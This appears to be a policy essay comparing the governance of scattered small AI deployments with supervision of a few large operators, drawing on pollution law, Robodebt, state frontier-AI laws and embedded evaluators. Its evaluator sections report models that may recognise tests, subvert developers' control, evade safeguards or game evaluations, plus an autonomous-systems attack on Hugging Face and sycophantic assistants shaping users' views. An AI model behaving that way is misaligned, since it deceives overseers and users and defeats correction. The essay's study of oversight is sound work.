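# Governing many small AI deployments compared with governing a few large ones

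## How small, scattered deployments differ from large, concentrated ones

Many of the laws, standards and company practices meant to keep AI from doing harm assume a system that a regulator can identify, such as one company's model or a program that one agency runs. But much AI use is scattered. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models in homes, shops and offices, and the harm that any one of them causes or suffers may be too small or too rare for anyone to notice a pattern.

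New Zealand offers an example of a large, visible deployment. In May 2026 its Parliament passed a law that lets the Ministry of Social Development use automated systems to decide on welfare benefits. *New Zealand Passes Law Allowing AI to Automate Welfare Benefit Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, lists efficiency and consistency as the government's reasons. The opposition warned of another Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients by averaging their incomes. *Modernising our processes*, a notice from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, describes one of the automated decisions. The service contacts caregivers 25 working days before a child turns 18 to ask whether the child is still dependent and in education. If the caregiver does not confirm this, the system drops the child from the payment. This is closer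 to a fixed rule than to machine learning, but a single ministry runs it for the whole country, and a person there must handle any review.

A chatbot, or an agent (a program that carries out tasks such as answering mail with little supervision), may be used in millions of homes and small firms. A father might ask it about his child's fever, and a café might let it answer customers' questions about allergens. Nobody decided that the country should get its fever advice or allergy warnings this way, and no office has a complete record of these exchanges.

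Three roles help distinguish these cases. A provider makes an AI model or system available to others, a deployer puts it to use for some purpose, and a user interacts with it directly. In the café, the AI company is the provider, the café is the deployer and the customer is the user. The father is both deployer and user, so a rule requiring paperwork from every deployer would apply to him too. In New Zealand, the ministry is the deployer, and the claimants, who have the most at stake, may never interact with the system directly. The ministry's system is a concentrated deployment, a large integration run by one identifiable body to which an investigator can trace a failure. The café's agent is a diffuse deployment, one of a great many small uses whose individual contributions to harm are hard to see.

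### How far AI has spread, and what that does to small risks

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users at the end of September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported from the same event that some 2.5 million businesses used OpenAI's products and more than 35 million people a week used its tools for office work and programming. Growth has been quick, as CTV News put weekly users at 900 million in late February and businesses at just over two million in July. These numbers cover only OpenAI, so they exclude its rivals and anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine.

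Scale of this sort changes what a small risk means. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system does some particular harm to one user in 10,000 each week. The number of people it reaches is the number of users times the rate:

1,200,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 120,000 people a week

The average user runs a risk of 0.01 percent in a given week, and of about 0.5 percent over a year if each week's risk is independent. Few people would give up a useful tool over that, yet across all users it adds up to a little over six million cases a year. The same average and total could come from a small risk shared by all users, with a different 120,000 people harmed each week, or from a serious danger to a small group, with the same 120,000 harmed repeatedly because they are ill, lonely or very young.

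### Five properties that separate the two cases

The most obvious difference is the number of responsible parties. When a benefits system goes wrong, one agency must answer for it, whoever wrote the software. Michigan's earlier automated system for unemployment insurance produced false findings of fraud, partly because it averaged claimants' income instead of checking individual pay cheques. Gilman, an expert interviewed in Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), insisted that officials could not pass the blame to a vendor or to the AI. Scattered deployments have no such obvious responsible party. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI, lists "diffusion of responsibility" first among its six types. In this type, many people build or use a technology and no one is uniquely accountable for the harm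 that follows.

The harm each deployer can cause differs just as sharply. In Britain, a single model gives a risk score to almost a million claims a year for advances on Universal Credit, the main welfare payment, according to Computer Weekly. If it misjudged one claim in a hundred (again an invented rate), one department would wrong nearly 10,000 people a year. If the café's agent answered 100 customers a week and got one answer in 10,000 dangerously wrong, the café would see that mistake about once every two years. A regulator could afford to send a team into the department for months. Sending even one inspector to the café would cost more than the harm the visit could prevent, though the cafés together may do far more damage than the department.

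Scattered uses of AI are also harder to see than concentrated ones. A concentrated system can be secretive, and campaigners accuse the British department of secrecy, but the information is held in one place. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, obtained internal documents about the scoring model, and a court or a parliamentary committee could demand more. People often do not notice scattered uses, even their own. Almost 65 percent of Americans do not recognise when they are using AI, according to Just Security's essay *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* People who do not know they are using a product cannot easily complain about it or choose another.

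Traceability is how easily a harm can be followed back to its cause. In 2026 thousands of New Zealand pensioners and veterans missed a winter heating payment, and other people had benefits wrongly suspended. The cause was a law change, not AI. The change had left the heating payment off a list of exemptions and overloaded staff with paperwork. *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (News Wire, 2026) recounts that by the end of August, within about a fortnight of the first failure coming to light, both problems had been traced to one statute and one ministry. Harm to the 120,000 people a week in the example above would be harder to trace. If the same misfortune strikes one person in 1,000 every week for reasons unrelated to AI, 1.2 million of the chatbot's users would suffer it anyway. The AI would raise that number by a tenth, and no individual victim could tell whether the AI had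 caused their case.

The last property is whether failures coincide. In a concentrated system they usually do, because one wrong rule affects every claim it is applied to. This makes the damage worse but easier to detect. *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (Axios, 2026) reports advice to states from Amanda Renteria of Code for America, a non-profit that helps governments with technology. She advises them to watch for sharp drops in eligibility as a sign that an AI system needs correcting, and to try programs in small counties first. Independent mistakes in a million cafés produce no such drop. Diffuse deployments can still fail together when they share a model or an update, a problem known as correlated failure.

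These properties are all matters of degree. A ministry may rent the same model that the café uses, in which case one provider supplies both the largest deployment in the country and the smallest.

### Diffuse use and diffuse running

How much that provider can see and control depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers the provider owns or rents, so every question passes through them even though the users are scattered. The provider can keep records, correct the model for all its customers at once, and close an account. But it lacks context. It may see a café's question about sesame without knowing that someone with an allergy is waiting for the reply. The café knows about that person but sees only its own few questions.

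The maker of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own equipment. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid*, compares the release of such a model to a puddle that spreads in many directions, because people copy and modify it. The computers running the model are then as scattered as its users, and the maker cannot monitor, correct or recall the copies. Governance tools that depend on the provider's control of the model stop working. Governance has to rely instead on whatever the copies still pass through or leave behind, such as the sites that distribute them, the cloud companies that rent out computing power, or a record of which products contain which model.

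Downloaded models would matter less if they were always much weaker than the leading ones, but Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, doubt that this gap is safe to rely on. They point out that a developer can make up for a weaker model by letting it work longer on each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by processing between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much text. However, Brundage notes that hardware spreads far more slowly than ideas or files, so a person with a copy of a model cannot run it at anything like its maker's scale. One household can run a downloaded model for its own use, but serving a million people takes a data centre, which is easy to find.

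### Three kinds of diffuse harm

Some diffuse harms are rare but severe. Almost every use goes well, but a very few end in something like a suicide or a serious crime. Writing in 2024 about the larger disasters of this type, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argued that AI developers have limited reason to pay for safeguards because they do not bear the cost of harms that spread across society. Kolt also argued that conventional risk analysis leads policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to measure.

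Other harms are individually small and matter only when added together. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, faced one soon after ChatGPT appeared. According to Kolt, the chatbot's answers looked reliable but were often wrong, people could produce them in enormous quantities, and the site could not check each one, so it banned them all. A single bad answer would have wasted only a few minutes of a reader's time. Critch and Russell give the older example of lead in food, which can slowly damage the mind even when the amount in each meal is too small to notice.

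The remaining kind is simultaneous failure, in which each deployment may be unimportant but many going wrong at the same moment cause damage. Critch and Russell cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from various companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed it.

A single hazard can do harm through both its average level and its peaks, a problem pollution economists have dealt with for decades. A river's average sediment load determines how quickly reservoirs fill, while its peak loads make floods worse. A policy that lowers the average may not lower the peaks. Similarly, a provider that reduces a chatbot's typical error may do little to prevent the very rare conversation that goes terribly wrong.

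### Accumulative risk and the tyranny of small decisions

Theorists have written most about small harms that add up. The idea goes back to the economist Alfred Kahn, who in 1966 described "the tyranny of small decisions". His example was the loss of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. Travellers chose trip by trip whether to go by train, car, bus or plane, and on any given day the choice made no difference to the railway's survival. The railway added up those choices and closed the service. Kahn asked how much each resident would have pledged every year to keep the trains available. He believed it would have exceeded what they actually spent on tickets. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces his general point that when a hundred consumers each choose x and together bring about an outcome X, it does not follow that they would have voted for X.

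The ecologist William Odum (1982) applied the argument to the environment in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland. No one planned the loss, and Odum thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes, but landowners converted hundreds of small tracts without anyone deciding what should happen to the marshes as a whole. He wanted stronger decision-making at higher levels and more scientists who study whole systems, but he was pessimistic about getting either because politicians and researchers find it easier to deal with small problems one at a time.

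*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) applies a version of this idea to AI. It defines accumulative risk as danger that builds up as a person's exchanges with an AI system repeat, come in a particular order, leave lasting traces or shape later exchanges. In its example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who inspected any one of them would pass it. But over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them, until the person finds it hard to consider other readings of the quarrel.

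The harms Kahn and Odum describe build up across many people, while this one builds up over time in one person's life. Both can happen at once. If thousands of employers rely on similar AI recommendations, a slight bias in each decision may shut out the same applicants everywhere they apply.

Li and colleagues accept the objection that nobody has shown repeated use of AI to be harmful, and they offer their comparison with social media as a guide to what researchers should investigate. The studies they review have mixed results. In a four-week trial, researchers assigned people to different modes and topics of chatbot conversation and found no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but this may be because people who are already struggling use it more. In another study, three weeks with a sycophantic assistant, one that agrees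 too readily, changed how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social contacts. In a third, AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness.

The objection succeeds against the claim that heavy use is harmful in itself. It is a weaker reason to stop looking for harm, because a trial of three or four weeks can show little about a habit that lasts for years. The sycophancy result also suggests that the assistant's design matters more than the hours people spend with it, and providers control the design. Odum could compare the acreage of marshes in 1950 with the acreage in 1970, but nobody has an agreed measure of independent judgment or trust in other people from before chatbots, so researchers could miss a slow decline or be unable to refute a false alarm.

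### Why runoff, medicines and software are useful comparisons

American water law has distinguished between concentrated and diffuse harm for half a century. The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires a permit to discharge pollutants from a point source into the waters it protects. It defines a point source as a "discernible, confined and discrete conveyance", such as a pipe or a ditch. Fertiliser and soil that rain washes off a farm are nonpoint source pollution, which has no such outlet. Congress left this pollution mainly to state programmes, which it has supported with federal grants since 1987. It did so partly because control over land use has traditionally belonged to states and localities, and partly because runoff from a field is harder to measure than discharge from a pipe.

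The economists John Braden and Kathleen Segerson explain that reason in the opening paper of *The Management of Nonpoint-Source Pollution* (1991), the proceedings of an AERE workshop. A regulator cannot observe what leaves each field. It cannot reliably infer this from what the farmer applied, because soil, weather and timing also affect runoff, or from the state of the river, which reflects everyone's runoff as well as a good deal of chance. Any one of these gaps might be manageable, but together they rule out the usual remedy of limiting or taxing each polluter's emissions. Regulators must instead target inputs or the condition of the water. Braden and Segerson expected no single indirect method to be enough, but argued that a combination could do better if its parts did not work against each other.

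Diffuse AI use has the same three gaps, though not always to the same degree. The provider of a hosted model has a record of each exchange, so it knows far more about its users than a water agency knows about its farmers. Whether anyone should read those records is a separate question, and Li and colleagues warn against using safety as an excuse for unlimited surveillance. Someone running a downloaded model at home is much harder to monitor, as the farmers are.

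Medicines are a useful comparison because regulators examine them before sale and still expect to miss some harms. A trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74 percent chance of including no case of a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. A 95 percent chance of including even one case would require about 30,000 patients. Drug agencies therefore watch for harm after a medicine goes on sale, which is called post-market surveillance, and they depend on scattered doctors and patients to report what they see. An AI company testing a model before release has the same difficulty detecting rare harms, and the problem is harder because the company may change the product every few weeks.

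Software is an even closer comparison, since AI is software. A programmer may build a product from hundreds of components that other people wrote, and a flaw in one component can appear in thousands of products whose owners have never heard of that component. Someone who writes a component usually has no list of who installed it and can't repair their copies. A company that has published an open-weight model is in the same position.

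## Direct supervision of a few large systems

An American factory that discharges waste through a pipe must apply for a permit and disclose who owns the factory, where the pipe is and what comes out. The permit limits the pollutants. The factory must sample its own discharge, send in the results, and report within 24 hours any breach that may endanger health. The regulator's staff can enter the site and take their own samples. If the factory exceeds its limits, the regulator can order changes or ask a court to stop the discharge.

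Regulators supervise banks and nuclear power stations in much the same way. They identify the operator, set conditions, require a risk assessment, inspect, receive incident reports, and order changes or a halt. The order matters because regulators can't set conditions for an operator they haven't identified, and inspectors need conditions to check against. Requiring a risk assessment puts the work of investigation on the operator, which knows its system best. Inspection is still necessary because the operator also has reasons to make the system look safer than it is.

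### Why it is affordable when operators are few

This routine takes a lot of skilled people's time. Six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, now work inside one company, Anthropic. Teams of that size at six companies would need 36 people. By comparison, an inspector who visited two businesses a day, 220 days a year, could visit 440 businesses a year. Visiting each of OpenAI's 2.5 million business customers once a year would take nearly 5,700 inspectors, not counting visits to people who use AI at home.

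Large operators can also pay for their own supervision. New York will charge large AI developers a proportional share of the cost of administering its disclosure rules, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Such a fee is negligible for a company with revenue in the hundreds of millions, but it would be noticeable for a small business such as a café.

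### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to follow parts of this routine, with the heaviest duties on a handful of very large companies. The laws mainly address the risk of catastrophes, defined roughly as disasters that kill or seriously injure dozens of people or do more than a billion dollars of damage.

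The operators are easy to find. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, the act requires each large developer to file a statement giving the names it trades under, its addresses and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it.

Developers write these conditions themselves, unlike the conditions in a factory's permit. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards and its plan for responding to incidents. California's SB 53 requires a yearly review, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. New York can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but this constrains a company less if its framework contains few commitments.

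Developers must also assess a model's risks before releasing it, and publish a summary of the assessment. Because a company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, California and New York also require a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes California's requirement.

The laws differ most on incidents and audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what developers must report under that law, including a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the staged start dates for Illinois's SB 315, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies its yearly audits as the main difference from the other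 two laws. The Illinois reporting deadline below comes from Particle News, which described the bill before the governor signed it in July 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours (in the bill) |
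| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours, to police or a public safety agency | Notice to law enforcement (in the bill) |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general (in the bill) |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

New York's 72-hour deadline starts running when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. The Wiley summary lists fines but no power to stop a release. California and New York receive documents from developers but have no auditor to check them.

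### Outside assessors inside the companies

The companies have begun to provide the missing inspections themselves. Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, cited the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

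In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outsiders lasting access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place among a bank's staff. Six people from METR had started by 15 October, with company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though it can insist on some redactions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders who see the evidence can at least publish their conclusions.

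OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

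Critics said this fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

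Anthropic reported signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that plausible, but he took the company's omission of Altman's pledge, which had gone further, as a sign of retreat.

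### What METR could and could not establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much outsiders can learn at different levels of access. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is low. METR (2026) examined one part of the February report, on whether a model could automate research and development. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. A staff survey was small and loosely worded, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its own view on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

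In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did the same for METR in October with the August edition. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

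The reviewers based that review only on the company's internal report and wrote it before the embedded team began work. Anthropic could have vetoed it but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had closer access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which it published in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of this evidence could be interpreted in several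 ways, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

Better access therefore solved one problem but exposed the difficulty of measuring risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and that a good score may mean only that a model has learned the test. By comparison, two laboratories measuring the phosphorus in a sample of river water will roughly agree. Cotra worried that people were talking about auditing before the science could support it. Operators can also misjudge more ordinary things. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in the classifiers, or automatic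 filters, that bear on its chemical and biological risk rating.

### Dependence, secrecy and capture

The assessors have access because the company granted it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, quoting its admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. There is a similar question about Goodfire's independence, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz said Goodfire turned the offer down, but he still thought its assignment looked like contract work.

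METR's record so far partly answers the concern about independence. It disclosed the ties itself and criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, even when the company could have blocked publication. But METR's reviews ended by agreeing that the risk was low, and nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded team concludes that a company must stop a profitable product. Apollo Research, which has an interest in embedded evaluation succeeding, warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The Illinois audits will be harder to revoke, because the law will require them from 2028.

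Secrecy is harder to remedy because some of it is justified. A full account of how a company trains its models could help a rival or a weapon-maker. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill that became SB 53 exempts reports to the state from public records law. New York's office will publish only anonymous totals. As a compromise, OpenAI lets assessors explain how redactions affect their conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so.

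Capture, in which supervised firms come to shape the rules and the people who enforce them, is a particular danger when a few firms hold most of the expertise. Anthropic supported SB 53 and later shared with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Critics said the draft would also have made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. In a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, and that a leading company can raise standards across the industry by example. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is evidence of good faith, but it does not remove the conflict of interest, since few people outside such companies know enough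 to draft the technical parts of a law.

### Critical suppliers to banks

Banks rent computing from the same few large technology companies, so one outage could stop many banks at once. No bank regulator used to supervise these companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets the European banking, insurance and markets authorities designate a technology supplier as critical, based on how many financial firms rely on it and how hard it would be to replace. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

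Each of the 19 suppliers has a lead overseer, which can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. The suppliers pay fees to cover the cost. A supplier that withholds information faces a penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why not, and the overseer cannot fine it for refusing. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks suspend their use of the service. This threat is weaker when a supplier is hard to replace, which is one of the criteria for putting it on the list.

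Britain's rules for critical third parties took effect at the same time. They let the financial regulators give binding directions to a supplier, but only if the Treasury has designated it. In January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any companies and urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers.

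### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a single owner from the start, the Department of Human Services, which began it in July 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Before then, staff had compared tax records with the incomes that claimants reported and investigated any mismatch. The new system divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the result as evidence of what the person had earned in each.

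Suppose someone worked for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat this person as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed, and would calculate a debt. The claimant then had to disprove it, often with payslips several years old. The department had made about 20,000 checks a year by hand, and automation let it start as many as 20,000 a week.

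People who could have stopped the scheme were warned early on. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. An appeal would have put the question before a higher court, but the government carried on without appealing. The national ombudsman also investigated that year, but a royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. The scheme had run for more than four years when the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

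After that, redress was fairly quick. The government promised refunds in May 2020. A year later, the judge who approved a settlement found that the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 the royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

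Having a single owner helped far more with the refunds than with finding the fault. The department had a record of every debt, so it could repay people who had never complained, which no one could do for the customers of a million cafés. But the department also held the legal advice, answered the ombudsman's questions and decided whether to appeal. Even when a regulator knows exactly whom to supervise, it may depend on that organisation for the facts.

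### What happens after release

Even honest supervision of an AI developer covers only part of the harm its models can do. New York's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. It also covers only certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model escaping control. If a chatbot's bad advice about fevers injured 60 children in 60 homes, the injuries would count as 60 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

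The embedded assessors' first assessments at OpenAI cover models during training and internal use, before most customers have access. That is a sensible time to check whether a model works against its developer, but many harms depend on the deployer's instructions and data, and on the people who rely on the answers. Supervising a large deployer such as a benefits ministry covers these things, because the ministry decides the cases itself and keeps the files. An assessor at the model's provider does not see them, and so could confirm in tests that the model handles questions about allergies well without knowing that a café had given its agent last year's menu.

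## Size thresholds and failures shared by many small deployments

Close supervision costs too much to apply to everyone, so a law that relies on it needs a rule for choosing whom to supervise. Lawmakers tend to set a numerical threshold because a company can check for itself whether it is above it. For AI, they have used the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue and the size of a service's audience. The EU also classifies AI systems by what people use them for, which takes more judgment.

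### What each measure misses

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations on numbers), and gives its provider extra duties. A regulator can apply this test before anyone outside the company has used the model. But as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*, the test covers only training. Drawing on earlier research, Ansari lists four ways to get a more capable model without crossing the threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge an existing one, or let a model do far more computing each time it answers. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers immediately, ten times the EU threshold, might take only 10^24, a tenth of the threshold, in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Ansari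 would still keep the threshold as a way to pick out models for closer examination.

Compute is also only loosely related to harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that a compute threshold can catch a harmless climate model and miss a cheap bot that spreads misinformation. (The EU avoids the first mistake by applying its threshold only to general-purpose models.) Wang and colleagues add that regulating a technique encourages people to switch to another. When the EU restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. They would use technical measures only where a rule about use is impractical, the danger is severe and comes from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm. Those conditions might cover a model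 that could help someone build a weapon, but would not cover one that gives bad advice about fevers.

New York's RAISE Act imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is a good measure of who can afford to comply, but a weaker measure of danger. A young company can have a powerful model before it has many customers, and the publisher of an open-weight model may earn almost nothing from copies that millions of people run.

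The EU's Digital Services Act counts users instead. An online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess the risks it poses to society and pay for an independent audit every year. Audience size is a better guide to the total harm from small risks, but the Act counts the users of one service at a time. If 10,000 businesses each built the same model into an app with 20,000 users, the model would reach 200 million people, yet every app would be far below the threshold. Nobody can count the users of a downloaded model, either.

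Size matters much less in the AI Act's high-risk classes. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring, welfare decisions and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. After an amendment in July 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products. Wang and colleagues favour this general approach because it ties the rules to the harm. But the classes leave out uses that nobody thought to list, such as a café's answers about allergens, and the Act exempts private individuals like the father with the feverish child.

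A general chatbot can also move in and out of a high-risk class from one question to the next. Wang and colleagues note that a deployer that changes a system's purpose can legally become its provider. If the café's owner asked the chatbot to rank job applicants, the café could take on the duties of a high-risk provider, possibly without the owner or the regulator ever noticing.

### The economic case for exemptions

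*Does Size Matter?*, a 2004 paper by the law professor Bradford, sets out the argument for exempting small businesses from regulation. Complying with a rule has a fixed cost, which is the same for every firm, and a variable cost, which grows with the firm's output. Bradford imagines a Federal Footwear Agency that limits how high basketball shoes can make a player jump. Every shoemaker must pay to read the rule and redesign its shoes, however few it sells, while the cost of extra materials depends on how many shoes it makes.

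The benefit of a rule usually grows with size too, because a bigger firm can do more damage. In the simplest version, suppose each unit of output brings a benefit b when the firm complies and a variable cost c, and the fixed cost is F. Regulating a firm of size s is worthwhile only if

bs > F + cs, which means s > F/(b − c)

Suppose a rule requires a risk assessment that costs a business $5,000 a year plus 1 cent per conversation, and prevents 3 cents of harm per conversation. The rule's benefits exceed its costs only above 250,000 conversations a year. The café has about 5,200, so it would spend nearly a dollar per conversation to prevent 3 cents of harm.

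Bradford found that this model supports small-business exemptions under any assumptions, but that the case for them is more ambiguous in practice. Deciding who qualifies also costs money. Small firms can also share fixed costs by buying compliance from a specialist, as some American firms did with standardised pension plans. An AI provider could fill this role by testing once how its model handles allergy questions and giving the results to every café, so that each owner only has to check the menu. This would lower F and therefore the size at which regulation becomes worthwhile.

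### When small contributors are most of the total

The calculation considers one firm at a time, so if a hundred firms each cause 1 percent of a problem, every one of them can use it to ask for an exemption. Legal scholars call this the one percent problem. They accept that many such exemptions are efficient, but they worry about problems that nobody can solve without the small contributors. Climate change is the main example, since almost any single source of carbon can be described as negligible. People also tend to treat a small percentage as zero, which makes the argument more persuasive than it should be. One proposed remedy is a carbon budget for Congress, under which any law that raised emissions would have to come with an offsetting cut.

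Courts have accepted arguments of this type. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Ober v. Whitman* (2001) describes a challenge to a federal air quality plan for the Phoenix, Arizona, area. The plan exempted very small sources of particle pollution from the review of new sources. The appeals court found nothing in the Clean Air Act that ruled out the exemption and let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keep it.

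Small sources generally produce most air pollution. Adelman (2014), in *Environmental Federalism when Numbers Matter More than Size*, analysed EPA data for 2005 and found that industrial plants rarely produced more than 15 percent of the national total of most pollutants, while vehicles, homes and small businesses produced far more. Small fixed sources, such as petrol stations and restaurants, emitted 54 percent of volatile organic compounds, which help to form smog. Coal-fired power stations were the main case in which a few big sources mattered most.

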